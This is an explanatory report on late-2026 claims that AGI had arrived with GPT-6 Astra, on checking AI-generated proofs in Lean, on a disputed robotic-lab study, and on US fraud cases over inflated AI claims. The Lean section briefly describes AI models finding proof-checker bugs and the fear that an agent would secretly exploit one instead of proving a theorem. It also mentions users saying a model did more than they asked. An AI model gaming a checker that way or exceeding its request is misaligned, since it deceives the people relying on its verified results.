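On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left others to decide whether Astra met their own definitions of AGI.

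He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said the world was in "the AGI era now", but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He also said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that this had not happened.

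Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." Roytburg reports that Huang credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Huang promised 400,000 more chips in the same post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

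This was Huang's second such declaration that year. TechSpot (2026) reports that in the first he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and suggests that both were attempts to sell chips. Nvidia gains if customers believe its chips produced AGI, but that doesn't show that Huang was insincere. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester. The same was largely true of Brockman. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

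### One model, two scores

People supporting these claims most often cited Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize ran the tests itself on unpublished games, so the result is more trustworthy than most scores in launch announcements.

The 99.9% came from the "provider adapter", a harness that uses two OpenAI settings to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long sessions. In the standard harness, Astra had only the notes it saved. The table gives its scores and the cost of each run at four levels of reasoning effort.

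| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves, and each move costs money. The adapter also lowered costs. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, the adapter cut token use by 49% and made Astra about 3.7 times as fast, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

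With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. Astra presumably had little hidden reasoning to preserve at this setting, so much of the adapter's benefit seems to have come from keeping a better record of the game. The choice of harness also mattered far more than the reasoning effort.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark" because it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. His claim is limited to the benchmark. The result shows that Astra can explore and learn the rules of this kind of game about as efficiently as people do, which models could not do six months earlier.

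### The comparison with 7.8%

The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, compares scores from two different setups. Astra's 99.9% came from the adapter, while the 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from the standard harness. Placed side by side, the scores make Astra look nearly thirteen times as good, and readers could easily miss the footnote about Astra's different settings. Constantin admits that The Next Web's own launch story repeated the comparison without explaining it.

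The fair comparison in the standard harness is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of about 55 points. The closest figures for the adapter comparison come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with the two settings turned on. Its standard score fell to 7.8% on the unpublished games. If its adapter score fell by the same proportion, it would be about 22%, and Astra's gain with the adapter would be about 78 points.

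So the real improvement was between about 55 and 78 points, depending on the harness. That is impressive, but OpenAI overstated it with a table that implied 92.

The headline of Constantin's article goes too far in the other direction by crediting the harness and not the model. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, on games that were easier for it, so the harness cannot explain why Astra did so much better.

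### Is memory a fair part of the system?

OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that the official harness handicapped its models in a way no customer would. In July, that harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record passed 175,000 characters it lost the oldest moves as well. A person solving a maze who forgot the reason for each step after taking it would look much less intelligent than they are.

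OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and sells them that way. According to the launch post, the two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This partly answers warnings from researchers and benchmark creators, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026), that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. That criticism may apply to other tests, but turning on two general settings is different from tailoring a model to these games.

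ARC Prize has good reasons for keeping the standard harness. If each company used its own software, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better engineering around it. A plain interface also exposes weaknesses that a company's software can hide. With the standard harness, Astra often failed to keep the information it needed when it had to decide for itself what to write down. People constantly make such decisions, for example when they take notes in a meeting, and making them well is part of the ability to learn.

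The adapter seems fair for testing whether Astra can learn these games, because people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. A fair report gives both scores, as ARC Prize did.

Even Astra's standard score of 62.7% may be better than it looks. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The human average can be this low because the scoring compares each player with the median player who finished. Astra's score, which comes from the unpublished games, is above the human average if those games are about as hard for people as the public ones. But they may not be, and the 48% is OpenAI's own estimate.

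Neither harness tests memory that carries over from one game to the next. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI would need a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that it makes little difference whether memories are in the model's weights or on a "scratchpad", as long as the system learns from its users and adapts to them. This standard is reasonable and similar to the one Burnell and colleagues use, but ARC-AGI-3 cannot test it, and the announcement included no other result that does.

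### The rest of the launch results

A model that had just become general should improve at nearly everything, or already be good at it. The scores in OpenAI's launch post are much less even than that:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
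| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

Astra more than doubled Sol's score on office tasks but still completed fewer than half of them. It hardly improved on design or the life sciences. On the index in the last row, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than Sol and finished behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7. The index doesn't measure the breadth of human cognition, but these scores make it hard to argue that Astra is AGI and that Sol and Fable are not. They also fit Brockman's uncertainty about which model was the first AGI.

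OpenAI did try to address contamination. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the computer-security test, could have reflected training on old, well-documented software flaws, so the company built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so Astra's success rate on the exploitable ones may be higher. Still, its perfect score on the first version clearly did not mean that it could exploit every flaw it was given.

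That second test includes another uneven comparison. The table gives Sol's score as 5.5%, but according to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns held Sol back, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Against that higher score, Astra's lead is still large, but its score is a bit more than three times Sol's instead of seven times. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, although readers who look only at the table will get the wrong ratio.

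Constantin reports that OpenAI also revised five of the published metrics in the table after the launch. News reports had already spread the original figures, so anyone who quotes Astra's launch scores should check which version they come from.

### Astra against the proposed definitions and tests

AGI Society, a research organisation, reviewed the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades and looked for evidence of Astra's performance on each. It started from the premise that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. The tests include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test, the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, and benchmarks for robots, video games and driverless cars.

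Nobody had tested Astra on several of these. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI disclosed a proof about the equations of fluid flow within days of the AGI claims, but the proof came from a more capable internal model, so it is not evidence that Astra can do the same.

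The ARC Prize Foundation did not treat its own benchmark as the deciding test either, and according to AGI Society, it cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. This follows from the foundation's definition of AGI, which covers *any* skill that a human can acquire. A set of puzzle games samples one kind of skill, so passing it leaves every other kind untested, though failing it is good evidence that a system has not reached AGI. ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and expects to replace each one as models improve.

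Forrester makes the same complaint about Marcus, who helped develop the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet. However, Marcus had agreed to those tasks in December 2024, before that definition appeared and long before Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. He could have replied more simply by using the definition itself. A system needs full marks for storing new memories to reach 100%, and Forrester accepts that Astra does not retain what it learns beyond the task.

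OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, but the launch post does not present any result as a test of that definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, instead uses the company's vaguer definition, "generally smarter than humans".

The available evidence suggests that Astra did not meet the charter's definition. It matched or beat professionals on 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and completed 41.4% of the tasks in AutomationBench, and Epoch AI would have sent back every piece of work Astra did there. None of these tests covers the whole economy, but the charter's threshold is "most" valuable work, and Astra fell short of half on both tests that produced a completion rate. Counting physical jobs would lower the share further.

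Brockman's and Huang's claims therefore hold up only under a loose definition, such as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's. Chatbots had already met that definition in 2023, so under it AGI could not have arrived with Astra's release. Under stricter definitions, either Astra fails or nobody has run the necessary tests. Both claims were overstated, though Brockman's was milder because he presented it as a personal opinion and invited disagreement. No published evidence shows that either man disbelieved what he said.

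### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes. That was 7.6 points higher than the standard score in September, and the gap between the two setups had shrunk from about 37 points to 30.

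The model scored 100% on the adapted version of the test, so that version can't show whether later models are better. The standard version can still show whether models are getting better at deciding what to remember. Many of the model's users complained that it misjudged what they wanted and did more than they had asked. This supports the foundation's refusal to treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, because a system can evidently infer the hidden goal of a puzzle game every time and still be poor at inferring what a customer means.

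### The panel that was meant to decide

For a time, OpenAI could not have settled the question alone under its agreement with Microsoft, which gave the companies different rights before and after AGI. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Such a panel could have supplied much of what the September claims lacked, because its members would have needed to agree on a definition and examine the evidence.

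The panel may no longer have any role. Stratechery's host told Brockman in their interview that he thought AGI was "finally" out of the Microsoft agreement. Brockman did not correct him, but an interviewer's passing remark is weak evidence about a contract. OpenAI's launch post does not mention asking a panel to examine Astra. Even under the 2025 terms, Brockman's statement might not have triggered a review, because he was giving his own opinion and the company had made no formal declaration for experts to verify.

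## How are claims of AI discoveries checked?

A claim that a machine has solved a particular problem is easier to test than a claim that it is AGI, because experts usually agree on what would count as a solution. They still have to check whether the solution is correct, whether it is new, and who or what produced it. In mathematics, software can now often check correctness within days, though it can't establish novelty or credit. Laboratory science has no comparable tool for checking correctness.

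### Ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, with references to known solutions. The list had 1,103 entries in October 2025, according to Sherwood News.

That month the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, said of this that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. He added that they had all been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

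Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the ten problems. Bloom's site listed them as "open", which meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted his post. OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs and acknowledged that the model had located existing work, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

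The error came from calling problems "previously unsolved" when they were only listed as open on a website. A message to Bloom, who keeps the list, would have exposed the mistake. Weil's claim was overstated, but nothing published suggests that he knew it was false. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that Bloom had missed.

Seven months later, in May 2026, OpenAI made a similar claim that held up. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, and this time it published comments from outside experts with the result. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, this was the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have accepted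 from humans. Bloom signed the companion paper, according to Live in the Future.

### How Lean checks a proof

Experts can read a short proof, but checking a long one may take them months, and they may still miss a mistake. With a proof assistant, a computer does most of this work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant mathematicians use most.

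The proof that the square of an odd number is odd shows what Lean needs:

1. A definition: *n* is odd if some whole number *k* makes *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. A statement: for every *n*, if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.
3. A proof: take the *k* that the assumption provides, and offer 2*k*² + 2*k* as the whole number that the definition requires for *n* × *n*.
4. A calculation: (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.

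If the author gave 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the two sides of the calculation would not match and Lean would reject the proof. The author does not have to prove everything from scratch, because new proofs can use the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, a shared library.

A small program called the kernel checks every inference in a formal proof. Readers have to trust the kernel, but not the person or AI model that wrote the proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs that year. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Some people feared that an AI agent would secretly exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, but Breitner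 had seen this only when somebody asked an agent to do it.

A false proof can also look valid even when the kernel works correctly. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in how Lean handled text. Two methods of calculation disagreed about whether a certain piece of text was empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof depended on an extra assumption that Lean's compiled code was correct. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and that list would have included this one.

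Until recently, writing formal proofs was too slow for most research. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI models can now translate a written proof into Lean themselves, sometimes overnight.

### The local smoothing conjecture

Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. It concerns waves that focus, as ripples do when they meet in the middle of a round pool. Under the conjecture, the most extreme focusing is brief, so focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. Guth, Wang and Zhang proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026).

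On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. It then asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand the result. They advised the company to release everything, and on 26 October it published the written and Lean proofs together, so anyone can rerun the check. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data", which fairly describes a correct proof that few people have yet understood.

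OpenAI announced two other results that day. One refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a proposed limit on how quickly computers can solve a standard kind of logic problem. Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. OpenAI also published a Lean version of this proof. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the three experts leading the group studying the proof wrote that their participation was not a certification.

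The other result concerned the mathematical existence of the theory of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI said it had formalised this proof too, but it withheld the AI's output on its expert group's advice. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* names the physicist David Gross as chair of the group that will interpret the output. Outsiders cannot repeat the check until OpenAI releases the files, so this result is harder to assess than the other two.

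### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. If true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. People announce false proofs of it every year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he had found a proof with Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper accompanied it. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code.

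Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers answered all four within a day.

| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | They used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted |
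| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Could it depend on a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

The communities certified the proof on 21 November. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems needed only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. This version passed six checkers.

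A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been claimed, but nobody can yet explain all of it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that the guide does not prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as open in late November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

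A proof written without AI and released the same day shows what the Lean files added. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which one mathematician had been reading for months. Within about eight hours of its release, people using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

### Navier-Stokes

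The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, within a week of the claims that AGI had arrived, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can "blow up", meaning they predict that a fluid's speed becomes infinite somewhere, which cannot happen in nature. Scientific American reported that the proof-checking software Lean had certified the proof.

The theorem proves blow-up for a fluid pushed by an outside force. The official statement of the Clay prize problem allows such a force, so a result of this kind can settle the problem. Blow-up without a force is a separate question and is still unproved. On 20 November, according to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao described a newly announced proof of that version as readable but incomplete.

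People also disagree about how OpenAI came to work on the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company took it up after learning of the method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean plays a major role in both groups' work. Lean can check both sets of proofs, but it cannot show who told whom what.

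### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean guarantees a theorem exactly as someone has written it, so a mistake in the statement matters more than anything in the proof. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would notice that quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. In November, Anthropic posted a proof that two classes of algebraic problems differ, and acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements matched the claim in ordinary language.

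A company can also publish code that proves less than the accompanying paper claims. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the Lean files do not state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, and according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) it warned that some results without Lean versions "could have issues". Three of those papers have since been retracted because of a sign error.

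A written proof may differ from the formal proof of the same theorem. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier-Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem, but anyone who wants to rely on the written proof has to check it separately.

A proof checker also cannot show whether a result is new. If somebody had translated the old solutions to the ten Erdős problems into Lean, its kernel would have accepted them all, but Weil's post would still have been wrong.

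Lean checks a proof the same way whether a machine worked alone or an expert guided it throughout. Torres cites a Quanta article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. VentureBeat reports that the Riemann work took about six weeks. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but some of the lesser results may be better evidence of what a model can do without help.

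It also matters which system did the work. According to AGI Society, OpenAI's stronger internal model found the Navier-Stokes proof, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and verified it.

Understanding a proof usually comes after accepting that it is correct. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher who proved a weaker form of one result in 2016 presumes OpenAI's proof is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists. But he finds the account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque" and expects to need time to digest the proof.

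Success at proving theorems is also weak evidence of breadth, even within mathematics. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that researchers, largely using AI, have searched roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three with a rank of at least 32. The record in 2024 was 29. But the searches use a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and no person or machine seems close to the new idea needed to show whether ranks have a limit.

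Companies can avoid much of this confusion by describing results narrowly. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a partial result about the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis. It said that Claude had not resolved the hypothesis, explained how two of its mathematicians had examined the work, and reported a Lean check. The announcement was still accurate when the full proof came three months later.

### An autonomous laboratory

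Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in Nature in November 2023 that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, worked on compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and scanned the products with X-rays. Other software then estimated what each product contained. If the target compound made up less than half of the product, the system could try a different recipe.

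The dispute concerned the X-ray step. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays in a characteristic pattern of peaks. To identify a compound, chemists calculate the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjust the structure until it fits the measurements. They can identify the wrong compound if the fit is poor or if several structures fit about equally well.

Robert Palgrave of University College London raised doubts within days. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues then examined each product and published their analysis in PRX Energy in March 2024. They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the automated fits were poor. The predicted structures also gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials similar elements often share positions at random. The critics judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes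 were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab's software had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, not as a set of perfect structural analyses. This is a reasonable defence of the automation, since the robots did choose recipes, run furnaces and produce compounds with little human help, but it is weaker support for the claim that the compounds were new, which depends on the analysis he conceded was imperfect.

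Critics disputed the novelty of the results in both the A-Lab paper and Weil's post. Bloom needed only to recognise some references to challenge the post, but the chemists who checked the A-Lab paper had to reinterpret dozens of measurements before they could compare its products with known materials. Their published analysis took more than three months.

Laboratory claims take longer to settle because some of the evidence is in a physical sample in one laboratory, rather than in a file that others can copy. A Lean proof contains every step, so dozens of people could repeat the Riemann check within a day. An X-ray pattern gives only partial information about a powder, so a sceptic who wants better evidence may have to obtain the sample or make it again, then use another technique that can distinguish the elements. If a second team fails to make the material, the original claim may be wrong,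 or the team may have used a slightly different temperature or an impure ingredient.

The same difficulty can arise in theoretical physics, even when the work is mathematical. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat describes it as unverified and actively contested. A proof checker could in principle confirm that the proposal's equations follow from its assumptions, but only observations could show that the equations describe gravity correctly.

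## When has an AI claim turned out to be fraud?

Proving fraud usually requires showing what somebody knew, whereas chemists could dispute the A-Lab's new materials without considering what its researchers believed. US prosecutors have won guilty pleas in a few AI cases since 2024, and regulators have settled more. Most of these cases involve companies that claimed software was doing work that people did by hand, or that misstated their finances.

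### What US law requires

The main federal rule against investment fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. To win a case over a false statement, the SEC has to show that:

- the statement was untrue, or misleading because of what it left out
- it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important
- the person who made it knew that it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true
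- the person made it in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, such as shares.

Investors who sue on their own behalf must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Prosecutors can charge the same conduct as a crime, but they have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, while the SEC only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act covers anyone who obtains money through a misleading statement when selling securities, and since 1980 the Supreme Court has read it to require only negligence. A founder who sincerely believes a claim but should have checked it can break this law. Several AI cases rest on this section, so they do not establish that anyone lied.

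The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove intent to show that advertising was deceptive. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. Advertisers also need reasonable evidence for a factual claim before they make it, so the FTC can win without proving that a product fails if the company had no good grounds for saying it worked.

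### Why "close to AGI" is hard to prosecute

Puffery is vague praise, such as "world-class" or "revolutionary". Courts do not treat it as fact, because no reasonable person would rely on it. A useful test is whether anyone could check the statement. An investigator can check "93% of orders are automated" by counting the orders and seeing how many a person handled. There is probably no way to check "We are close to AGI", because people don't agree on what AGI is or how near counts as close.

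The law also protects some opinions and forecasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. A 1995 law protects listed companies from investors' lawsuits over many forecasts if the companies attach specific warnings. This protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not use it for forecasts made in their own first offerings.

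A claim about AGI can lose these protections. Suppose a chief executive tells investors that a system is "close to AGI, and already does 90% of our office work without help", knowing that the real figure is 40%. The 90% claim is a false statement of fact. "Close to AGI" may be puffery, but it could also be fraudulent if emails showed that the executive privately thought AGI was decades away.

### Nate's automated shopping

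Nate said its app would let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below consists of the government's allegations.

In February 2020 an employee of one investor asked how often a person had to step in. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%" and that it was above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. At the time, workers were placing virtually all orders by hand. In June 2021, the month Nate closed its next funding round, an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence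 Investment Fraud Scheme* describes hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre who completed the purchases.

Two investors each invested $4 million in Nate in spring 2020, and the 2021 round raised about $34 million, for a total of about $42 million. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares. Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all of their investment.

Saniger qualified his answer about the success rate, asking the investor to consider "the automation piece only" and to assume a user base that represented the entire world. His lawyers could argue that he was describing how the technology should perform, not what was happening to actual orders, but the investor had asked about the failure rate "today". That defence would be harder to make for other alleged statements, such as his telling an investor that the average order took only 10 seconds to process.

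The evidence of intent comes mostly from inside the company. The SEC alleges that engineers repeatedly told Saniger they had no working AI, and that he ordered them not to tell other employees. According to the Department of Justice, he restricted access to a dashboard that displayed the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. Nate did employ data scientists who were trying to build the AI, so Saniger may have expected it to work one day. That expectation would help defend a forecast, but not a statement about orders people were already placing.

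*The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case against Saniger as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. As of June 2026, Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, and the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. Each charge carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the system's "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) explains that this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Presto also had off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, who entered every order when restaurants used the first version of Presto's own technology. They still entered about 70% of orders with a more advanced version,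 which Presto began testing in June 2023.

Several Presto executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was giving investors the 95% figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That August, Presto was still saying that its system took more than 95% of orders without human intervention, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*. It corrected the record in filings from October to December, after learning of the SEC's investigation.

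Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the law but imposed no civil penalty. The main charge, under section 17(a)(2), did not require proof of intent, and the order does not find that Presto intended to deceive. However, the executives' messages suggest that some of them knew investors were getting the wrong impression.

Nisli, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, suggests that a founder's optimism becomes securities fraud when the AI label is fabricated. Fabrication makes the clearest cases, but a company with real AI can also break the law by misstating how well it works. Presto's system did turn speech into text, but the claim about what happened next was misleading.

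### Guilty pleas and settlements

The clearest completed case is YouPlus, because its founder, Shaukat Shamim, admitted the facts. He told investors that neural networks analysed online videos and predicted marketing results. In reality, employees in India watched the videos and made PowerPoint presentations about them, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 2.5 Years In Prison*.

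Shamim also claimed that the company's 2018 revenue was $4.6 million, when it was below $100,000, and he altered bank statements to show payments from companies such as Coca-Cola and Netflix. The Department of Justice links the $6.4 million he obtained to the lies about revenue and customers, so it is unclear whether the false claim about AI alone would have sent him to prison.

The table compares this case with four others. Quinn Emanuel describes the case against the head of Kubient, an advertising-technology company. The SEC announced its settlements with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions together (SEC, 2024) and its settlement with Destiny Robotics separately (SEC, 2024).

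| Company | Claim about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouPlus | Neural networks analysed videos | Founder pleaded guilty, 30 months in prison |
| Kubient | Software had checked hundreds of millions of rows of data for fake advertising views | Chief executive pleaded guilty, a year and a day in prison |
| Delphia | AI predicted which companies and trends would succeed | Settled, $225,000 penalty |
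| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Settled, $175,000 penalty |
| Destiny Robotics | A humanoid home assistant would be ready by 2023 | Company and founder settled |

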